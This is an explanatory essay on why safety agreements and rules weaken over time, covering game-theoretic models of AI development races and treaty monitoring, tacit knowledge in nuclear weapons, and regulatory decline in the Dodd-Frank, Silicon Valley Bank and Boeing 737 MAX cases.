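In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can pause and resume whenever they like. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and a disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research. The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

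Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) when both firms race than when both pace, and a firm that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α. The outcome depends on how the hazard rate, suitably averaged over the race, compares with these two numbers.

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain permanent pacing.
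- Between the two numbers, pacing and racing are both equilibria, even though both firms would do better by pacing.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

In the middle range, a firm can't bring about restraint just by slowing down. In one example, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races could slow down until the rival catches up and then resume. It would get 0.340 times its initial profit rate, compared with 0.345 from racing immediately, and that small difference is enough to keep the race going.

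The firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either departs from it. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat works only if they detect cheating quickly enough. If α is 2, β is 1, *g* is 0.5 and the discount rate is 3, and the hazard rate is the same however far capabilities are ahead of safety, the paper's formula gives these limits:

| Hazard rate while ahead of safety research | Longest detection delay that sustains pacing |
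|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

With a delay of 0.5, an agreement would hold at a hazard rate of 0.9 but collapse at 0.8. So firms could return to racing because they had become slightly less worried about disaster, even if the danger was still serious. They could also do so because one of them began keeping new systems secret for longer before release.

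Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedding outside evaluators in AI companies could reduce this delay. Their earlier warning about transparency doesn't apply here because each firm knows the other is rational. An evaluator who also reassured each firm about its rival's intentions would help in both models.

### Races with no second round

In some races, rivals may have no chance to respond to each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

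If nobody knows any team's capability, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, lowering safety only adds ε to the risk of disaster. These effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so safety falls as enmity or the number of teams increases. Safety rises with μ because a higher μ makes skill matter more than lowering safety. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2.

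| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information is harmful here because a team that learns that a rival is close will cut safety to stay ahead. If all capabilities are public and *e* is 1, a team leading by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

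But information can also reveal that a rival is far behind, which lets the leader take more care. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares these two effects for states developing a dangerous military technology. In its model, states take less risk when all capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Neither model includes responses to cheating, so neither is evidence against inspections to check compliance with an agreement. They do suggest that inspectors should be careful about revealing how close the rivals are.

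A rival that is behind may be harder to restrain than one that is ahead. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager (2022), considers an agreement in which the weaker side gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such an agreement can sometimes enforce itself, but when technological dominance is very valuable, it works only if the gap between the two sides is within a certain range. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' choices depended on their opponent's behaviour and on whether they were ahead or behind. After adjustment for these factors, participants' general willingness to take risks did not significantly predict unsafe choices. A laboratory game can't show how governments or companies would behave, but the result suggests that choosing cautious leaders may not be enough to restrain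 them.

### Spending a safety gain on speed

A safety gain can disappear even if nobody breaks an agreement, because competitors may use safer methods to build more powerful systems instead of to reduce risk. Suppose a discovery halves the chance of disaster at every level of performance. A company that accepted a 10% risk can now build a more powerful system that would previously have carried a 20% risk, and still face a 10% risk.

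The political scientist Robert Trager and four co-authors study this possibility in a model that the research group Modeling Cooperation turned into a web app. People often respond to safety equipment such as seat belts by taking more risk, but the added risk usually cancels only part of the benefit. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that competition can make developers give up the whole benefit, because a company that uses the discovery only to become safer may fall behind.

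The effect of a safer method depends on whether companies can still improve performance by taking more risk. A reckless company may already be at the point where more risk barely improves performance, so a safer method simply makes its system safer. A more careful company still has room to take extra risk, so a small safety improvement may not reduce the danger, although a large enough one will. Total risk can even rise, but Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice because it requires quite restrictive assumptions.

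Rewarding careful developers is not a reliable solution either. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers may fail to improve safety if their competitors are almost as safety-conscious.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. The firms still use better safety methods to advance faster, but if they pace themselves they never get ahead of what those methods can handle. Faster safety research also reduces the extra growth they could get by racing. Safety research is therefore more likely to produce a lasting gain if rivals have already agreed to keep within its limits. But constant racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

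### Cycles of cooperation and defection

All these models assume that players work out their best strategy. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, instead let strategies spread through a population according to how well they do, with occasional random changes. Players meet in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and either always defect, always cooperate, or play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move.

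The population moves in a cycle. When everyone defects, a few tit-for-tat players can start to spread because they cooperate with one another and lose little to defectors. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* calculates that a single tit-for-tat player has a 1.3% chance of eventually taking over a population of 100 defectors, compared with 1% if its strategy made no difference.

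Once the defectors are gone, tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators behave alike, so being ready to retaliate no longer helps and can even hurt. If one tit-for-tat player defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and the two may punish each other for many rounds. Unconditional cooperators avoid these feuds, so they spread. But they never punish anyone, so a defector can exploit all of them, and defection takes over again.

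Cooperation therefore removes the threat that made retaliation useful, and a successful agreement could plausibly weaken in the same way. States that haven't caught a cheat for decades may come to see inspections mainly as a source of false accusations. The analogy is loose, though, because a few governments that plan ahead are very different from a large population that copies successful strategies.

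Although every period of cooperation in these cycles eventually ends, the population can still spend nearly all its time playing tit-for-tat. How long each phase lasts depends on how quickly another strategy can replace it. Unconditional cooperators soon lose to defectors, but tit-for-tat may last much longer if feuds are rare and its disadvantage is small. For example, if defection lasts 20 years on average, tit-for-tat 100 years and unconditional cooperation 5 years, the population plays tit-for-tat 80% of the time.

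This result depends on how new strategies appear. Imhof and colleagues assume that a player who changes strategy is equally likely to adopt either of the other two. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, tried other reasonable assumptions and found less cooperation.

Rivals can therefore return to racing in every model that allows them to change course, and they are likely to if they detect cheating slowly, expect to gain a lot by racing alone, or stop punishing defectors. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, however, firms that have begun to pace themselves can continue forever if the danger stays high enough and they keep detecting cheating in time. We can't predict from the models whether rivals will reach that point, because for many values of risk and delay both restraint and racing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each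 side expects the other to do.

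## Does technical progress make restraint harder to keep?

In most of the models discussed so far, the number of rivals is fixed and cheating is as hard in the tenth year of an agreement as in the first. Technical progress can change both. As tools, materials and know-how get cheaper, more parties can break a restraint, and each can do it faster.

Suppose a weapon costs $1 billion to develop, ten organisations can afford it, and the cost halves every two years. After 20 years it costs about $1 million, and perhaps a thousand organisations can afford it. If each organisation's chance of breaking a ban stays at 0.1% per year, independently of the others, the yearly chance that at least one breaks it rises from 1% to 63%, solely because more organisations can afford the weapon.

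Technical progress lets those who could already afford the weapon build it faster, or in a smaller building that is easier to hide. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, restraint fails if detection takes too long, so inspectors who work as quickly as before may now detect a violation too late to preserve it.

Costs often fall because people can buy what they once had to make or learn. During the Second World War, women with hand-operated calculators did much of the arithmetic for the first plutonium bomb. MacKenzie (1996) points out in *Knowing Machines* that by the mid-1990s anyone could easily buy a computer as fast as those in American weapons laboratories in the early 1970s. A biologist can now order DNA with a specified sequence instead of assembling it by hand. In AI, better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. A treaty that capped the computing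 power used to train a system would therefore allow more capable systems every year, unless negotiators kept lowering the cap.

But technical progress can also make inspections cheaper, so its overall effect depends on whether cheating or catching cheats improves faster.

### Plan A

A recent proposal for AI could depend heavily on whether technical progress makes restraint harder to keep. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the proposal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

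In the scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Each declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train new systems only in audited facilities and make their research transparent. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that would let each country take its time without worrying that the other was cutting corners.

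Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan's slower pace is meant to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, give governments time to respond, and limit job losses and the concentration of power. Semafor reports that some supporters of faster development reject the idea that superintelligence would be so dangerous. Even people who accept that idea need a reason to think the pause would last five years.

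### What a country can do alone

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models whether two countries could keep such an agreement, and first considers what happens without one. A leading country is six months ahead of a follower. In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research closes the gap at a constant speed *a*, and learning from the leader's discoveries closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops when the gap is *G*, the follower catches up after ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months.

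The follower slows as it gets closer because there is less to learn from the leader. With Gan's numbers, learning from the leader initially provides 81% of the follower's progress, and the follower takes 12 months to close the six-month lead. So the leader could pause alone for up to a year and do safety research. In the simulation, this lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%.

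To hold back for longer without losing its lead, the leader would have to slow down instead of stopping. It could stay just ahead by using about 0.85% of its computing power for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. But if it did no extra safety research, the chance of catastrophe would still be 72%, mostly because of the follower's systems.

A domestic safety rule can increase the danger when a rival is racing. In the model, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65% if there is no rival. If the follower is racing, the same ceiling raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader most in the final stage, when AI is most powerful, which gives the follower time to build equally powerful systems with less knowledge of how to make them safe.

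A pause by both countries could last longer and remove more risk. A two-year pause would leave a 7% chance of catastrophe, and a three-year pause 2.3%. These figures assume that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other's programme. If it can't, a two-year pause would still leave a 79% chance.

### Why an agreement could run out of time

Gan models the agreement as a prisoner's dilemma with inspections. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and isn't caught in time, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. A country that catches its rival in time can restart its own programme, and both then get 1.

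A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter it. Monitoring has to catch the follower before it draws level with the leader. If drawing level takes *w* months and monitoring detects cheating at an average rate of *m* times per month, the chance of detection in time is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). Halving the time available therefore doubles the rate of detection needed to keep the same chance.

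Monitoring with a detection rate of *m* per month lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Pausing leaves each country 1.5 better off than racing, so neither will accept a detection rate above 0.056 per month. At that rate, it takes 6.89 months to reach a 32% chance of detection. If the follower can catch up faster than this, the monitoring needed to deter it lowers each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

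During the pause, both countries' computing power continues to double every six months. Because of diminishing returns, the speed at which the follower could do research doubles only every year. A follower that cheated two years into the pause could do its own research four times as fast as at the start, but it would not learn from the leader any faster.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Detection rate needed per month | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
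|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, the countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring, even though the gap between their systems is the same as on the first day. The next table shows how other assumptions would change that date.

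| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

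Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause itself safer, which gives both countries more to lose by cheating and more reason to pay for monitoring. The example stops applying at 31.8 months because Gan assumes a three-year pause, and by then the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating country could catch up.

Deterrence also gives quite weak protection in this model. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

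### How much the numbers can tell us

The dates are illustrative. Gan takes the speed and danger of AI development from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and chooses the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence. The general mechanism is less sensitive to these assumptions. If AI takes 36 months instead of 18 to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top scientists, the agreement lasts until month 19.1 instead of 18.9.

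The example isn't a direct test of Plan A either. Its pause is two years shorter than Plan A's and begins at an earlier stage, when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI. The example also assumes that computing power keeps growing. A treaty that stopped the growth in chips would remove the cause of the shrinking catch-up time, but it would be much more demanding.

One important assumption is that even a temporary lead is valuable. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but if the leader restarts after three years, it still finishes first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat.

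The payoffs also assume milder risks than the rest of the simulation. If racing carries the simulation's full 80% chance of catastrophe, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to resume racing is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less dangerous, so the agreement can hold between months 6.1 and 10.4. If racing carries only a 28% chance of catastrophe, cooperation is worth so little that the countries stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. An agreement may therefore need a danger large enough to make restraint worthwhile but small enough to make the threat of racing believable.

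Gan leaves out false alarms and the possibility that inspections expose military secrets, both of which could make an agreement harder to keep. Repeated renewals could make it easier to keep, because a country that cheated would risk losing future cooperation. The model shows how cheating gets faster as technology improves, but because it has only two countries, it can't show how many more parties become able to cheat.

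### Can people forget how to build a weapon?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that some know-how disappears when people stop practising, because it is tacit. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have not written down and perhaps can't, such as how to ride a bicycle. If weapons designers retired without training successors, others would have to relearn much of their work by trial and error, so people could uninvent nuclear weapons in this limited sense.

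The original plan for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. The physicists already understood the basic idea of the bomb when they began in 1943, and one future Nobel laureate thought the design would be easy once they had the plutonium. But within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the difficulty lay in practical tasks, such as moulding explosives without cracks and finding crucibles that could hold molten plutonium.

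MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who said that computer programs still couldn't replace experienced judgment. They considered a prediction of an explosion's power pretty good if it came within 25% of the actual power. New designers took about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't.

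The history of other countries' programmes is a third kind of evidence. The dates in MacKenzie suggest that later programmes were not much faster than the first, although they should have been if written knowledge were enough.

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
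| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 |

Soviet scientists set out to copy the American bomb from a detailed description supplied by the spy Klaus Fuchs, but they still had to repeat many of the calculations and experiments. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but none of them knew how to make the crucibles. Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested design from China and took several years to master it.

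These dates are weaker evidence than they look, because every country in the table had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and some had less money or urgency than the United States. It isn't clear how much of the time went into relearning skills. The later countries' first tests also all seem to have worked. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which may have given them a motive to exaggerate the need for experience, but colleagues who supported a ban also thought experience mattered.

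Tacit knowledge also gives less protection against simple weapons. In the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude nuclear device fairly quickly. But buying equipment doesn't remove the need for skill. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought furnaces for casting uranium, a press suitable for shaping explosives and high-speed cameras for studying implosions. It still needed time to learn to use them, and had not solved all the problems of designing a bomb by the time it lost the war.

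If a ban ends all practice, equipment gets cheaper, as Gan's model would suggest, but fewer and fewer people know how to use it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats this loss of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, along with dismantling the materials and institutions that support the weapons.

### Fogbank

The United States has lost some of this knowledge by accident. Fogbank is a classified material used in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began refurbishing the W76, it needed more Fogbank but no longer knew how to make it. The agency had kept few records of the process used in the 1980s, and many of the people with experience had retired.

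Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* reports that engineers found a possible process for making Fogbank in March 2007, but the material had problems in its final tests. The agency made Fogbank a major priority that September and, after another failure, found a working process about a year later. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the agency spent $69 million on the production problems, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late.

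Lost knowledge was only part of the cause. GAO found that the agency had recognised the risk and planned to build a new plant early, practise in an existing pilot plant and consider a substitute material. But it opened the new plant about a year late, didn't use the pilot plant as planned and developed a substitute only late in the process. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation therefore reads the report as evidence of bad management rather than a general loss of expertise.

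The agency later said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the original. So an organisation with money, laboratories and samples of the finished product could recover the knowledge within a few years. A state starting with less would probably take longer, but the case suggests that losing knowledge delays rearmament rather than preventing it.

### Software and published biology

Software is easier to spread than a weapon design because the finished product can be copied exactly. Someone who receives the plans for a bomb still has to build it, whereas the file containing a trained AI system is the system itself, and running it takes only suitable computers and enough skill. Even if people forgot how to train such a system, any remaining copies would keep its capabilities.

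Building a new frontier system is different because training one involves many practical decisions, and experienced engineers probably know things they have never published. This could slow a follower that has only papers and code. Gan's figure of 81% for learning from the leader doesn't show how large the delay would be, because it follows from the assumed lead and catch-up time, not from measurements of how knowledge spreads.

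Biology is somewhere between the two. Anyone can copy a published genetic sequence, but growing, testing and handling an organism takes laboratory skill. A machine or a commercial service can replace some of that skill. No one can withdraw a published method once people have copies.

Skills disappear only if people stop using them. Few people outside weapons programmes need to shape explosives precisely enough to compress plutonium, so a ban could end nearly all practice of that skill. But medical researchers would keep using many of the techniques needed to make a dangerous pathogen even if every country gave up biological weapons. Engineers would also keep practising their skills during a pause like Plan A's. They would run large AI systems and do safety research throughout the five years, and most of them would still be working when it ended.

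## How do profit and lobbying weaken rules that remain in force?

Technical change can weaken a rule unintentionally, but companies often want to weaken safety rules because complying with them costs money. They can usually get relief without getting the rule repealed. A legislature can exempt most of the companies a law used to cover. A regulator can put off writing the detailed requirements or let companies check their own work. Scholars call it regulatory capture when a rule or regulator ends up serving the industry it governs.

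### Concentrated benefits and diffuse costs

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small industry can defeat a much larger public. Suppose a safety rule costs each of ten companies $100 million a year and prevents $5 of harm a year to each of 300 million people. The rule is worth keeping, because it prevents $1.5 billion in harm a year and costs $1 billion. Suppose also that a lobbying campaign would raise the chance of repeal by 30 percentage points. Each company can expect to gain $30 million a year, so any one of them could pay for a $20 million campaign by itself and still profit. Each member of the public can expect to lose $1.50 a year. Even people who know this have little reason to act, because one letter to a politician hardly changes the outcome, and people who don't write get the same protection if the rule survives.

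A crisis can temporarily reverse this imbalance. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, by the law professor John Coffee (2012), argues that a crash encourages ambitious politicians to organise the public, because angry voters will reward them for it. But the anger fades, while the rule costs companies as much in its tenth year as in its first. The companies also keep permanent staff who know the rule's details and can wait for a sympathetic government.

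Olson's argument describes a tendency, and the public sometimes does better than it implies. Ziegler and Woolley (2016) found in *After Dodd-Frank* that small advocacy groups opposed the American financial industry much more successfully after the 2008 crisis than existing theories predicted.

### The regulatory sine curve

Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, describes a "regulatory sine curve" in which legislators pass strict laws after a crash, regulators then apply them half-heartedly, and legislators eventually cut them back. Coffee traces the pattern to the South Sea Bubble of 1720, when the British Parliament banned new joint-stock companies without a royal charter. This example fits the cycle poorly, because Parliament passed the ban in June, a few months before the South Sea Company's share price collapsed. The ban lasted until railway promoters needed to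 raise large sums. American laws passed after the crash of 1929 lasted about half a century before regulators began to loosen them.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the 2008 financial crisis, weakened much faster. One section required regulators to curb bonuses that encourage bankers to take dangerous risks. The rules they proposed in 2011 would have let each large bank's board decide which employees, apart from top executives, could cause serious losses and should therefore be covered. Regulators never adopted these rules or a revised version from 2016. By 2018 the section had achieved almost nothing, although Congress had not repealed it.

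Coffee suggests that Dodd-Frank was unusually easy to weaken because its purpose was abstract. Few voters care exactly how much capital a bank must hold, and many like easy credit, so banks could present looser rules as help for borrowers. He also notes that the European Union had been slower both to tighten and to loosen its rules, perhaps because no single party can win control of the whole system.

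The strict periods Coffee describes are less regular than a sine curve, lasting from a few years to more than half a century, and he accepts that the rules still in place in 2018 were better than those before the crisis. Some loosening also corrects mistakes. Dodd-Frank imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets, a threshold Coffee thinks was probably too low. Congress raised it to $250 billion in 2018, which he thinks may be too high. Whether this was a lapse depends on how dangerous the banks between the two thresholds were.

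### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was one of those banks. In 2015 its chief executive, Greg Becker, asked Congress for a higher threshold, and Fortune (2023) reports that he said the bank posed no systemic risk. Mother Jones (2023) puts the cost of the lobbying effort that followed at about half a million dollars. That was very little to spend on avoiding years of stricter requirements. SVB's lobbying can't explain the 2018 law by itself, since many other banks wanted the change and members of both parties voted for it.

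Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. The bank put much of its money into securities that lost value when interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover fully. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. Managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank.

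The Federal Reserve, the US central bank and SVB's main federal supervisor, compared the rules in force at the time with those SVB would otherwise have faced.

| Requirement | Under the old rules | In March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First stress test by supervisors | 2020 | 2024 |
| Stress tests run by the bank for regulators | Twice a year | None |
| Bank's own tests of its access to cash | Monthly | Quarterly |
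| Enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress | Yes | No such requirement yet |
| Unrealised losses on securities available for sale | Reduce the bank's capital | Bank could leave them out |

In February 2023, SVB had only 83% of the liquid assets it would have needed to meet the old liquidity requirement, a shortfall of about $14 billion. Counting its unrealised losses would have reduced its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%.

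The old rules might not have saved the bank. An extra $14 billion would have covered only about a third of the first day's withdrawals. But under stricter rules, SVB might have managed its money differently and avoided the run, or it might have limited its size and foreign business to avoid some of those rules. Federal Reserve staff concluded in the review's *Key Takeaways* that stricter requirements would probably have made SVB more resilient but "may not have prevented the firm's failure".

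Weaker supervision may have mattered as much as weaker rules. The Federal Reserve's review (2023) found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved safety warnings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks. The review partly blamed a policy change after 2018 that emphasised reducing the burden on banks and made supervisors reluctant to escalate problems.

Others dispute this. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* puts more blame on inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases. In September 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced the first findings of an outside review by the consulting firm Starling. NBC Palm Springs's *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that Starling found supervisors knew or should have known about Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses by March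 2022. Starling attributed their slow response partly to a longstanding culture of avoiding risk, and said the 2018 changes had not caused it.

Both reviews come from people with a stake in the answer. Michael Barr, who led the earlier one, favours stricter rules. Bowman voted for the 2019 regulations that implemented the new law, and senators objected in a letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that Starling had close ties to the official who designed those regulations. The findings are also partly compatible, because even if supervisors would have been slow under any rules, Congress and the Federal Reserve had removed requirements that SVB would have failed.

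Later in 2023, after the bank's failure, regulators proposed higher capital requirements, but banks campaigned against them and the proposal stalled. In his speech *Deregulating in a Financial Boom* (2026), Barr estimated that recent changes and proposals would cut the capital required of the eight largest banks by 6%, or $60 billion. He also said that the share of large banks rated well managed had doubled under a weaker rating system. In September the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to finalise changes to its stress tests (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). The board will now invite comments on its models and scenarios every year, which could expose errors in the tests but could also help banks prepare for them.

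### The Boeing 737 MAX

Commercial pressure can also weaken how officials apply a safety rule without changing the rule. In December 2010 the European manufacturer Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with more efficient engines. The following July, American Airlines, an important Boeing customer, ordered large numbers of Airbus aircraft. Boeing had been considering a new design, but it decided to compete sooner by putting new engines on the 737, which first flew in 1967.

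The new engines were larger and sat further forward, so they tended to push the aircraft's nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. Boeing originally planned a weak version for rare, high-speed conditions, but engineers later extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail's horizontal stabiliser about four times as far. The final version relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and could activate repeatedly if that sensor failed.

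Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who decided on training didn't know how powerful the system had become.

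American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf, because the agency has too few engineers to do all the checks itself. During the MAX programme, it delegated more and more of this work to Boeing, including work on MCAS. These employees had to represent the FAA while Boeing paid them and its managers wanted the aircraft finished. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report, some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency.

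On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air flight from Jakarta until it crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It reminded pilots of an emergency procedure but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days.

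Official inquiries agreed that MCAS was badly designed, but disagreed about delegation. A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities found that the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked, and saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who represented the agency. The House committee's Democratic majority blamed production pressure, concealment by Boeing and weak oversight. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary considered the delegation system effective and recommended improving rather than ending it. Commercial pressure may not explain every failure. Indonesian investigators also found maintenance and crew errors in the first crash. Organisations can also gradually come to accept departures from their own standards, which sociologists call the normalisation of deviance.

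The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once for each event and can't overpower the pilot, and pilots must train in a simulator. A law passed the next month requires manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems and gives the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. It also set a two-year deadline after which new aircraft would need a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. Boeing missed the deadline for two more versions of the MAX and lobbied for an exemption. Congress granted it in December 2022, but required other safety improvements in return.

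### Why flying became safer anyway

The MAX crashes were an exception to a strong safety record. MIT researchers Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. The risk of dying on a flight fell by a factor of about 39 while manufacturers and airlines competed hard and the FAA delegated much of its work.

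Better technology explains part of this, but aviation also has some protection against the imbalance Olson described. A crash is sudden, public and usually traceable to a cause. Passengers may avoid an airline they consider unsafe, and independent investigators publish what went wrong. Pilots are organised and have a strong personal interest in safety, and foreign regulators can ground an aircraft even if its home regulator hesitates. The MAX grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion, far more than it could have saved by avoiding simulator training.

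The profit motive therefore encourages safety when a company expects to pay for its own failures soon. It protects much less well against disasters that are rare, take decades to develop or would cost far more than the company is worth. A bank can profit from a risky strategy for years before it fails, and its executives can keep most of what they earned in the meantime.

### Rules that protect companies or cost too much

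Aviation also had a rule worth repealing. From 1938, the US Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and routes, and for forty years it allowed no new airline to join the major carriers. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978 but kept the FAA's safety rules, and flying continued to get safer.

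The South Sea Company supported the ban of 1720 because it wanted to eliminate competitors. Critics say some AI companies propose regulation for a similar reason.

Other rules do more harm than good. In 2005 the FAA decided not to require safety seats for children under two, because it expected the extra fares to make some families drive instead, which is much more dangerous. Romano, in *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, traces the high cost of implementing the Dodd-Frank Act to its political origins. Coffee accepts that hurried laws can go too far. For example, a 2002 accounting law led to audits that were too expensive for smaller companies, and regulators soon relaxed the requirements. He replies that the second half of the cycle quickly removes such mistakes, but also removes rules worth keeping.

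### Reforms that create their own defenders

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik examined what happened to major American reforms after Congress passed them. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but Congress soon began adding new ones. A 1996 farm law was meant to end subsidies that rose when crop prices fell. When prices fell, Congress gave farmers emergency payments, and in 2002 it brought back subsidies linked to prices.

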